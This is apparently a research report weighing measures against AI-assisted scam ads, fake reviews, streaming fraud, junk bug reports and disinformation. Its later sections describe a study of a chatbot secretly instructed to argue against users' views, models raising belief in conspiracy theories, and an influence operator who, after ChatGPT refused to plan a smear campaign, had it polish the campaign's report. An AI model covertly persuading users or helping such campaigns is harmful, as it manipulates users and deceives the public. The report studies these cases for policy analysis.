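A scammer can also work through someone with a genuine identity. Meta found an advertising company in Tainan, Taiwan, that was running large numbers of ads in the names of fake investment experts. The ads led people to chat groups on other services. A real company can presumably pass an identity check, but the check also gives investigators someone to trace. Meta gave the details to the government, and police and prosecutors broke up the group.

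### Removing more ads while people lose less

The Tainan case comes from *Meta最新數據公開！2026年主動下架 310萬詐騙廣告* (蘇, 2026), which also gives Meta's figures for Taiwan. Between 1 January and 13 July 2026, the company removed more than 3.1 million scam ads and disabled more than 40,000 advertising accounts.

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether Taiwan's problem was getting better or worse. Meta might remove more ads because it has become better at finding them or because scammers are posting more. Each removal also adds one to the total, whether Meta blocked the ad before anyone saw it or removed it after a million views, when it may have already done most of its damage. Scammers can also use AI to turn one ad into a hundred variants, and removing all of them adds a hundred to the total without protecting a hundred times as many people.

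Taiwan's official figures show that the number of scam ads removed can have little to do with the harm scams cause. Meta had blocked over 10 million scam ads aimed at Taiwan since March 2024. If that count is comparable with the one for 2026, removals rose from roughly 310,000 a month before 2026 to more than 480,000 a month in 2026. Yet the police dashboard recorded 43% fewer fraud cases and 71% less money lost in July 2026 than in August 2024.

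The average loss per case therefore fell by about half, as would be expected if Taiwan had mainly reduced investment scams, which cause large losses and were the target of the advertising law. The fall is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two months, and a few large frauds can distort a single month. Taiwan was also fighting fraud in several other ways, so the figures can't show how much of the fall was due to verification.

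Scam losses in Taiwan are still very large. Opposition legislators complained in September 2026 that people there had lost NT$164.3 billion (about $5.6 billion) in two years, and that 90% of scam ads came from Meta's platforms, according to the broadcaster 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. The 90% is a share of ads, not losses, and many of the losses may have begun with a phone call or a message.

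The same legislators said the ministry's fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case, or about $1,000, when the law allows up to NT$100 million. They want clear rules for setting fines, and want platforms to open local branches that would share liability. Campaign Asia's *Meta hit with second fine in Taiwan over Facebook ad transparency issues* reports larger penalties of NT$1 million and NT$15 million for failing to disclose advertiser information required by Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Meta's fines for 2025 came to about $590,000, less than 0.2% of the $342 million a year that rule-breaking ads had been bringing in.

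The law can be effective even when fines are low. Meta complied because it expected enormous penalties, and a company that complies has less to be fined for. But if Meta learns that a typical violation brings a $1,000 fine, the threat of penalties may no longer be enough to make it comply.

In June 2026, Meta wrongly suspended many Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts in Taiwan and elsewhere, apparently because of faulty age checks rather than anti-scam enforcement. Meta said an error had triggered the checks on the wrong accounts and that it had restored the great majority of them, according to 中央社's *Threads、IG無預警停權 Meta致歉* (2026). *Meta年齡驗證機制技術出包致全球FB、IG帳號誤封 數發部促快速復權* (魯, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry linked the fault to safety measures for teenagers that Meta had announced in May. A faulty advertiser check could lock out honest businesses in the same way, so regulators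 should count wrongful rejections as well as removals.

### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore also requires advertiser verification. Its police reported in February 2024 that more than 90% of people defrauded through social media had met the scammer on Facebook or Instagram.

Platforms that verify advertisers must still decide which ads to reject. In autumn 2024, the police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people in Singapore, and Meta staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. They judged the others, which included offers of fake concert tickets and 80% off a designer brand, to "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". A scammer who proves their identity and then posts an ad like these could stay on the platform until the police catch them.

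Cooperation has since grown. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reported in September that the police were helping Meta's investigators find whole networks of scammers. The police can help because they hear from victims and can tell Meta which accounts defrauded them. Meta can then see what other accounts the same people control. The 3.7 million figure is another count of actions and doesn't measure how much less money people lost.

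The European Union could apply pressure on a much larger scale. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission found that millions of these ads had been shown billions of times in the EU. It faulted Meta for not properly assessing tactics such as AI-generated videos of public figures who appear to have profited from an investment, and for not doing enough to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk.

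The finding is preliminary, so the Commission has not yet ruled that Meta broke the law. Meta can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission suggested remedies including advertiser verification, easier reporting, and sharing warnings with banks.

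Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta said it already used advertiser verification, among other measures, and had removed 159 million scam ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. These figures don't really address the Commission's complaint, which was about the ads that people saw.

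Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be at least $12 billion. By Meta's own estimates, verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $11.6 billion in the first year at that level of revenue, if it lost the full 4.8%. A fine near the maximum could therefore change Meta's decision, as the threat of fines did in Taiwan, though the Commission may well impose much less. If Meta verified advertisers only in the EU, some of the blocked ads would presumably move to other countries again. Those countries would be more likely to notice this time, because the EU is a market of about 450 million people.

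### Blocking calls at the phone company

Phone companies offer a useful comparison because the effect of cutting off a single large operation was easy to see. The operation placed more than five billion robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice) about car warranties in three months of 2021. In July 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, ordered them to stop carrying the operation's calls. The FCC later cited an estimate from RoboKiller, which sells call-blocking software, that car-warranty robocalls had fallen by 99%.

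That is far better than the 29% Meta measured after verification, for a few likely reasons. One group was behind a very large share of the calls, whereas thousands of advertisers run scams on Meta. The order also applied to every US phone company, so the group couldn't reach Americans by moving to a less careful one. And the calls were easy to recognise because there were billions of them, all selling much the same thing.

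The total number of robocalls hardly changed. YouMail, another call-blocking company, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion in both 2021 and 2022, and about 55 billion in 2023. So people's phones can ring about as often as before even when one kind of call falls by 99%. These totals include legal calls such as appointment reminders, so they don't show whether other scammers took over. Neither company measured how much money the callers took.

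In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need a person's consent before using such a voice in a robocall. The ruling came shortly after New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in a primary.

The ruling closed a possible loophole, but it didn't block any calls. It works by raising the expected penalty, which matters more to a telemarketer with a registered business than to a fraudster already breaking the law from abroad. Even in the Biden case, the FCC's $6 million fine against the political consultant responsible was for faking the caller's number and didn't depend on the AI ruling. The phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

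Neither approach does much to stop a scammer who clones one man's voice and calls his grandmother. The call is already illegal as fraud, and a phone company that looks for sudden surges in identical calls would see only one person phoning another.

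## What has worked against fake reviews and mass-produced content?

Fake reviews earn money through a marketplace's rankings, and machine-made songs through a streaming service's royalties, so the company that runs the platform can cut off the income even if the content keeps arriving. Where companies have tried this, it seems to have done more to protect the money than to reduce submissions.

### How sellers buy reviews

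Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in large private groups on Facebook and other sites. Typically, a shopper orders the product, posts a five-star review and gets the price back from the seller. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) collected data on these groups by hand and then tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices on Amazon.

Many kinds of product appeared in the groups, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. After a seller bought reviews, the product's average rating and number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. A higher rating persuades shoppers and also moves the product up the search results (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021, *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work*).

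Showing that fake reviews increase sales is harder, since a seller might buy reviews and cut the price in the same week. Sherry He and colleagues addressed this problem by using a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy. They concluded that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

Fake reviews seem to have hurt shoppers as well as honest competitors. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their ratings fell and their share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the fake reviews mostly promoted poor products rather than helping good ones get noticed.

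Because the boost is short, a marketplace that deletes a fake review within a week takes away most of what the seller paid for, while one that waits six months takes away very little.

AI doesn't save much money for sellers who refund reviewers' purchases. To use invented figures, suppose a seller refunds $25 for each of 100 reviews, and AI saves each reviewer $1 worth of writing time. Even if the seller gets all of that saving, the cost falls only from $2,500 to $2,400. The expensive part is a real purchase from a believable account. AI should make more difference on websites that accept reviews from anyone who signs up.

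### The case against Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing service that used to include a tool for writing reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of helping its subscribers deceive people. According to the complaint, one subscriber generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a month, and another generated more than 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services.

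Rytr's tool generated reviews from very little input and made up the rest. The FTC said the reviews contained specific details that would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the agency banned it from offering any service dedicated to or advertised for generating reviews.

A year later, under a new majority, the FTC cancelled the ban. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against it in 2024, now chaired the agency. The White House had also told the FTC to review its past orders and change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

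The legal question was when a company is responsible for giving others the means to deceive. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the agency discussed three situations in which it might be, and decided that Rytr's case fitted none of them:

- **The company supplies the deceptive material.** The FTC said the complaint didn't allege that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing, only that its customers might have.
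- **The product is inherently deceptive.** Rytr's tool also had an honest use, since a real customer could ask it for a first draft and edit the result.
- **The company knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive.** The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew this, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

The FTC also rejected a charge that the service was unfair, because the complaint had not shown that the service was likely to cause substantial injury.

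The lack of evidence that the reviews were published is a serious weakness in the original case, since a review that stays in a Rytr account deceives nobody. The argument about knowledge is less convincing. Ferguson compared Rytr to companies that make pencils and paper, which someone could also use to write a false advertisement. But a pencil manufacturer has no record of a customer writing 39,200 reviews of replica handbags, and Rytr had one. A limit on the number of reviews per account would have stopped that customer while preserving the honest use that the FTC later said the ban had overlooked.

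The ban and its cancellation probably both had little effect on the number of fake reviews. The ban applied to one company for about a year, and the FTC had defined the forbidden service narrowly. Anyone who wanted a fake review could still ask a general-purpose chatbot for one.

### Punishing the people who use fake reviews

The FTC also tackles fake reviews through its Consumer Reviews Rule, which took effect in 2024 and applies no matter who or what wrote the review. It bars businesses from using fake reviews, paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or suppressing negative ones. A violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

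Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes the Rytr decision as part of a shift in the FTC's attention from technology that people could use for fake reviews to the act of publishing them. In this report's terms, that is a shift from supply-side to demand-side intervention.

The maximum penalty is high enough to deter a seller who expects to get caught. If 100 fake reviews add $10,000 in profit and each one counts as a violation, the seller could owe $5.3 million. Even a 1 in 500 chance of paying that much would make the reviews unprofitable. The chance would have to be much higher if the FTC usually settled for less, or if the seller could close the business and start again under another name.

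By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false claims of how much customers could earn. The agency also sent warning letters to ten companies in December.

Enforcement picked up in 2026. The FTC reached a settlement with TruHeight, which sells supplements that are supposed to make children taller. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the FTC then brought a case against Premium Home Service, and that Minnesota's attorney general sued the company at the same time. These cases may make American companies more careful, but they will probably do less to deter an overseas seller with a disposable Amazon shop.

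The UK's 2025 ban on fake reviews applies to the websites that host them as well as to the people who buy and sell them. Including websites could make a big difference because a marketplace can see which accounts review the same products, how quickly a new product collects five-star ratings, and whether the reviewers bought it. A government agency would have to request that information one case at a time.

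Nobody seems to have measured whether either law reduced the number of fake reviews. Researchers could find out by repeating the study by He and colleagues. They could count how many products sellers promote in the Facebook groups, and compare sellers who target British shoppers with those who target countries without such a ban. They would also need to check whether recruitment had moved to more private groups.

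### Why AI-written reviews are hard to count

Any estimate of how many reviews AI writes depends on the detector. OpenAI's 2023 detector caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. At those rates, it would have flagged 9% of the reviews on a website where AI had written none of them and 10.7% where AI had written a tenth, results that would be easy to confuse.

Better detectors reduce this problem, but even a small error rate matters when AI-written reviews are rare. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 10,000 of every million human-written reviews. An estimate that AI wrote 2% or 3% of reviews therefore means little without the detector's error rates on real reviews, which are short and often full of mistakes.

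Shoppers need to know whether a review is honest, and even a perfect detector of AI-written text couldn't determine that. If a marketplace deleted all AI-written text, it would remove an honest review by someone who bought a kettle and asked a chatbot to tidy up their opinion. It would keep a review by a shopper who got a refund for praising the kettle in their own words.

### Songs made for bots

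Music streaming services have a similar problem. Many pay artists from a shared pot, in proportion to how often their music is played. Fraudsters exploit this by generating thousands of songs, uploading them in bulk and paying for bots to play them (The Next Web, 2026). One American pleaded guilty to an $8 million fraud of this kind.

Suppose the pot holds $1 million and real listeners play 100 million songs. A fraudster who adds a million fake plays gets about $9,900, all of it from the other artists. If the fraudster spreads those plays over 10,000 songs, each song needs only 100, which looks less suspicious than a million plays of one song. AI makes it much cheaper to produce the 10,000 songs, but the fraudster still has to pay for the bots.

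The French streaming service Deezer has published unusually detailed figures on AI-generated music. It began detecting fully AI-generated tracks at the start of 2025 and has kept them out of recommendations and editorial playlists since that year. In June 2025 it started labelling them for listeners. Uploads of these tracks have grown quickly since then.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of new tracks |
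|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | About 60,000 | 39% |
| June 2026 | About 90,000 | Over 50% at the peak |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

The figures for November come from Deezer (2025) and those for January from Deezer (2026). As of October, these tracks still attracted only 1–3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, depending on the month. Deezer doesn't pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

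Keeping AI songs out of recommendations mainly reduces how many real people hear them. It does little to stop this kind of fraud, because a bot can play a song that Deezer never recommends. Withholding royalties takes away the fraudster's income, and Deezer does this for fraudulent streams of human-made music too.

The same figures imply that most of the fraud Deezer caught used music that wasn't AI-generated, so restricting AI music generators wouldn't end streaming fraud. About 8% of all streams on Deezer were fraudulent in 2025. If AI tracks made up 3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent AI streams were about 2.6% of all streams, or roughly a third of the fraud. If AI tracks made up only 1% of streams, they accounted for about a tenth of the fraud.

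Deezer attributes AI tracks' small share of listening to its exclusion of them from recommendations. That could be right, since 97% of people in a survey it commissioned couldn't tell AI songs from a human one in a blind test. But Deezer has no comparison group of AI tracks that it did recommend. Many of the songs might have found few listeners anyway, because their owners made them for bots to play.

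### Who pays for the flood of songs

Deezer's measures clearly haven't stopped people from uploading AI music. One likely reason is that musicians and fraudsters usually send songs to many services at once through a distributor. Leaving Deezer out would save them little or nothing, even if they expected to earn nothing there. A fraudster may also hope that some fake streams will escape detection, and Deezer can count only the ones it catches.

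Uploads might fall if the larger services also refused to pay. Deezer has licensed its detector to other companies since January 2026, which could help. The licensing also gives Deezer a commercial reason to present the detector as a success.

Deezer reports that its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones, which would make it far more accurate than the old text detectors. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag at most nine human ones. Over a year, up to 3,300 human-made tracks could still be wrongly flagged and lose recommendations, which a new artist might depend on heavily.

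Until recently, Deezer also had to keep storing the songs. In July 2026, it announced that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). This should save Deezer some money, but it is hard on people who make AI music for honest reasons. Deezer won't recommend their songs, and may then delete them because nobody has listened.

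Google's 2024 policy on mass-produced web pages also targets spammers' income. Pages that Google removes from its search results or ranks lower get fewer visitors, so they earn less from advertising. The policy's effect on spam is hard to isolate because spammers have also lost income to Google's AI summaries, which can answer a question without sending anyone to a website. Honest websites can lose visitors to those summaries too, so a fall in spammers' income doesn't necessarily mean Google has become better at singling out spam.

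### What happened when curl stopped paying

curl is a free program that other software uses to transfer data. In *The pressure*, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at about 30 billion. From 2019, people who found security flaws in curl could claim a reward, known as a bug bounty. The scheme paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or at least $1,150 for each.

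Then people began submitting vulnerability reports that AI had made up. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI "slop" and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% had been real. Each false report could take volunteers and staff a long time to disprove, while the sender lost almost nothing.

Some people suggested an entry fee. With a fee of $20 and a 5% success rate, reporters would pay $400 for every real vulnerability they found, so careless reporting would be expensive. Stenberg preferred to end the bounty. He thought international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people with genuine findings.

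The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. This is what happened to the reports:

| Period | Bounty | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | More than double the rate of previous years | About 5% |
| February 2026 | No | Far fewer | Not published |
| March–April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |
| May 2026 | No | More than one a day | Not published |
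| Late October 2026 | No | About ten a day for several days | Not published |

The lull in reports to curl in February, after it ended its bounty, may have had more to do with a change of website than with the bounty. Curl had also stopped taking reports through HackerOne, a website where many security researchers look for bounties, and had asked people to use GitHub instead. In March it went back to HackerOne, still without offering money, and the number of reports rose sharply.

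The reports had also become much better. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring, even though every report in recent months involved AI. AI tools had become good enough to find real flaws. When someone asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", which suggests that ending the bounty did not cause the improvement.

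Stenberg suspected that money was a big reason curl received so many bad reports. But HackerOne's figures showed that the number of reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply, so the bounty alone can't explain curl's problem. In April 2026, developers from more than two dozen projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same recent change in their own security reports.

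Better reports didn't mean less work. For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, about 5 described real vulnerabilities and 95 did not. In the same length of time in spring 2026, it would have received about 200, of which 30 were real and 170 were not. curl was therefore learning about six times as many vulnerabilities, but it also had almost 80% more unconfirmed reports to check. (Many of those did point to ordinary bugs.)

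Ending the bounty doesn't seem to have driven away people who could find real flaws, which was the main risk. It saved some money for the Internet Bug Bounty, the outside programme that had funded the rewards. But it did not protect the people who had to read the reports. In May, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on the reports and might have to cut his hours.

The project has since tried to limit the work directly. It accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026, according to the software company Pinggy (2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in his weekly newsletter that nobody could have more than two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they used AI. Limits like these make sense when most submissions are useful but there are too many of them, because filtering out false reports wouldn't solve that problem.

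curl can't simply ignore the less serious reports. If it refuses to register a real vulnerability, the person who found it can appeal and get another organisation to do so. From 26 October, curl therefore asked people to post reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help check and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Some of the cost of all those reports has thus moved from curl's developers to the people who use it.

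## Does either approach work against disinformation?

Some operators spread disinformation for profit, and taking away the income can deter them, just as a seller gives up on fake reviews that stop making money. It can't deter a government that wants to damage Ukraine's reputation, because that government doesn't expect its propaganda to make a profit.

### Who pays for false stories?

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024) divides the suppliers of misinformation into people who earn money from clicks, partisans who want their side to win, and states that run influence operations.

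AI makes the click business harder to starve, as it did with the invented email scam. Suppose a website publishes 1,000 false stories a month and each earns $2 from advertising. If writers charge $1.50 per story, the owner makes $500 a month, and the site stops being profitable once the advertising network withholds a quarter of the income. If a model writes each story for 2 cents, the network has to withhold 99%. (These figures are invented and leave out the cost of running the site.)

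The network also needs a reason to look for such sites, since it usually earns a share of their ad revenue. Startups that detect bots and coordinated accounts found a much smaller market than they had hoped. Schiffrin reported in 2022 that Google and Facebook largely didn't hire small firms for this kind of screening.

Some people who write propaganda for states are also motivated by money. The staff behind one Chinese campaign probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. Withholding ad revenue wouldn't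 hurt these businesses, because their clients pay them. Freezing the clients' payments might, if banks could identify those payments.

The client may not get much influence for the money. One campaign defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. A hired operator in Pakistan had instructions to post 20 times a day from every fake account and send daily progress reports. OpenAI thought the campaign seemed designed to give the appearance of engagement. AI is very useful to a contractor on such terms, who can use it to meet the quota whether or not anyone reads the posts.

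### The view that content was never scarce

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because audience demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already held far more false stories than anyone read, nearly all of them free, and a small group of very active users did most of the reading. Extra stories would compete for the same attention. Citing earlier research, the paper argued that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.

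The magazine *Wired* collected 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all of them and found no intent to deceive in 39. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters.

They estimated that making something similar to any of the other 39 without AI, perhaps by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Many successful fakes that year were much cruder. Someone edited a video of the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi to remove the word "not", so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued misinformation about the US election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content.

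This is good evidence that campaigns didn't need AI to make a single convincing fake. It is weaker evidence about disinformation in general, because the 78 cases are ones that somebody noticed, and a striking video is easier to notice than a thousand dull articles. The price comparison also works only for single items. A campaign can easily spend a few hundred dollars on a fake robocall, but a website that publishes a hundred articles a day couldn't afford that much for each one.

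### A propaganda site that switched to AI

One such website was DC Weekly, which posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected a nearly complete record of its articles. Until September 2023, the operators copied stories from other sites and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. After that, they had an OpenAI model rewrite the stories. They revealed this by accidentally publishing some of the model's notes, including one that described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

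Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published much less than usual in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the new output with that of the busier months before then. The articles also covered a wider range of topics. The operators had previously relied on a few highly partisan sites, but could now take a story from a mainstream outlet or Russian state media and have the model translate or slant it.

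Wack and colleagues tested whether quality had suffered by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets made readers considerably more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible with either set.

So the operators got many more articles without making each one noticeably worse. That is a real uplift, and it counts against the idea that AI had nothing to offer propagandists. But their alternative was copying and pasting, which was already almost free. If OpenAI had found and banned them, they could have gone back to it. Their output might have fallen by 58%, to its old level, with no loss of persuasiveness per article. (Other things may have changed at the site in the same month, in which case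 the true uplift was smaller or larger.)

Wack and colleagues didn't measure how many people read the extra articles, so their results are compatible with the view that attention is scarce. Most of the articles seem to have been there to make the site look genuine. The operation's main purpose was to spread a dozen or so invented stories, such as one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media.

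The operation continued after the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Several similar sites then appeared, posing as outlets from other American cities.

### What happens when people do listen

In experiments, conversations with a chatbot now change people's minds quite easily. This weakens another part of the older argument, Kapoor and Narayanan's view that it would be extremely hard, with or without AI, to convince people of false claims that didn't fit their views.

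*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models discussed a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it, and could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it.

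In nearly all such studies, though, researchers pay people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind.

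| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert chatbot had few openings to mention basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen it do so. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of the covert chatbot's users still never saw a mention. The rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the chatbot's weak effect. Even among people who did hear the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, probably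 because a passing remark in a chat about household bills is a weak argument.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the open conversation, since Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterward. In a separate test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, and the effect shrank by 40% within three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times that of the covert campaign.

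A determined company could go further by training a model to persuade, rather than just instructing it to, or by making it raise politics more often. But users rated even the restrained version as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The choice of basic income as the topic also made persuasion easier, because few Americans have firm opinions on it. A small effect could still matter if the service were large enough. A shift of one percentage point among 10 million voters is 100,000 people.

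In that scenario the AI company itself is the offender, so its refusals and account bans would not help. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors ask the chatbot the same questions over time and check whether the answers have become more political. Such audits are a demand-side measure because they make manipulation riskier for the company.

Outside operators can't rewrite ChatGPT's instructions, so they have to start the conversation themselves. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might befriend people on social media and then feed them misinformation, but dismissed the idea as entirely speculative. Scammers now do something similar. In one romance scam that OpenAI disrupted, they used an AI "receptionist" to flirt with Indonesian men before passing them on to Telegram. The scammers still had to buy targeted advertisements to find the men, and a propagandist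 would probably have to do the same.

The cost of reaching people limits how much AI can save a campaign. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching the voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign would therefore save between a quarter and about half of its money, even though the conversation itself costs almost nothing. With a budget of $1 million, it could persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. This gain is useful, but much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing would suggest.

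Tadepalli (2026) concludes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuading people on a large scale outside studies. A successful covert campaign would be hard to spot, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that none exists.

### How far the banned operations reached

AI companies' reports on the influence operations they ban are some of the best evidence about real campaigns. OpenAI rates each operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity on one platform that doesn't spread) to 6.

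| Operation | Audience it reached | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns about US technology policy | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Russian "think tank" that claimed to be in Israel | Few views, but 10,000–20,000 followers on each of several Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Content for the Rybar network | Many accounts with tens of thousands of followers | High 3 |
| Defence of Konstantin Rudnev | Single-digit engagement on Facebook, some articles on Argentinian news sites | Low 4 |
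| Russian commentary on African politics | One Facebook page with about 3,000 followers, articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian front organisation in Latin America | False stories that operatives said news outlets had picked up | 5 |

In the Rybar operation, a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. This was close to a natural experiment, since both tweets came from the same model and prompt and differed mostly in who posted them.

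Operations with higher ratings earned them by placing articles with real news outlets. Many of the African articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI searched Norway's national research repository and the university's library and found no trace of him. An editor could have run the same searches in a few minutes. This kind of check is similar to advertiser verification, and it works the same way whether a model or a person wrote the article.

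The last operation in the table, the Russian one behind the Mia Clark persona, used AI least in its most important work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) describes it alongside an Iranian operation that, according to Bot Mutiny, placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had disrupted at level 5. Its research centre hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published was these people's own original research. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, so refusals might have hindered that part, but they could not have stopped research done by people. Even an operator who isn't seeking income has to pay such people,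 and those payments might be easier to trace than the text.

These ratings probably understate what influence operations can do, because OpenAI can rate only the ones it catches. They could also overstate it in some cases, since OpenAI often relies on what operatives reported to their superiors, and operatives have a reason to exaggerate their success.

### What refusals and labels can do

Refusals can limit disinformation from the model that refuses. When Costello and colleagues asked for arguments in favour of conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Telling other models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at spreading the theories. An operator spreading disinformation wouldn't give that instruction, so the provider would have to build it into the model.

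An accuracy rule would have hindered DC Weekly less, because its rewritten articles kept the facts and quotations from real news stories and changed the tone. The operators would have had to write only the dozen invented stories by hand.

A Chinese case shows how little a model's refusal can hinder a state. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The user's reports also described hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese open-weight models.

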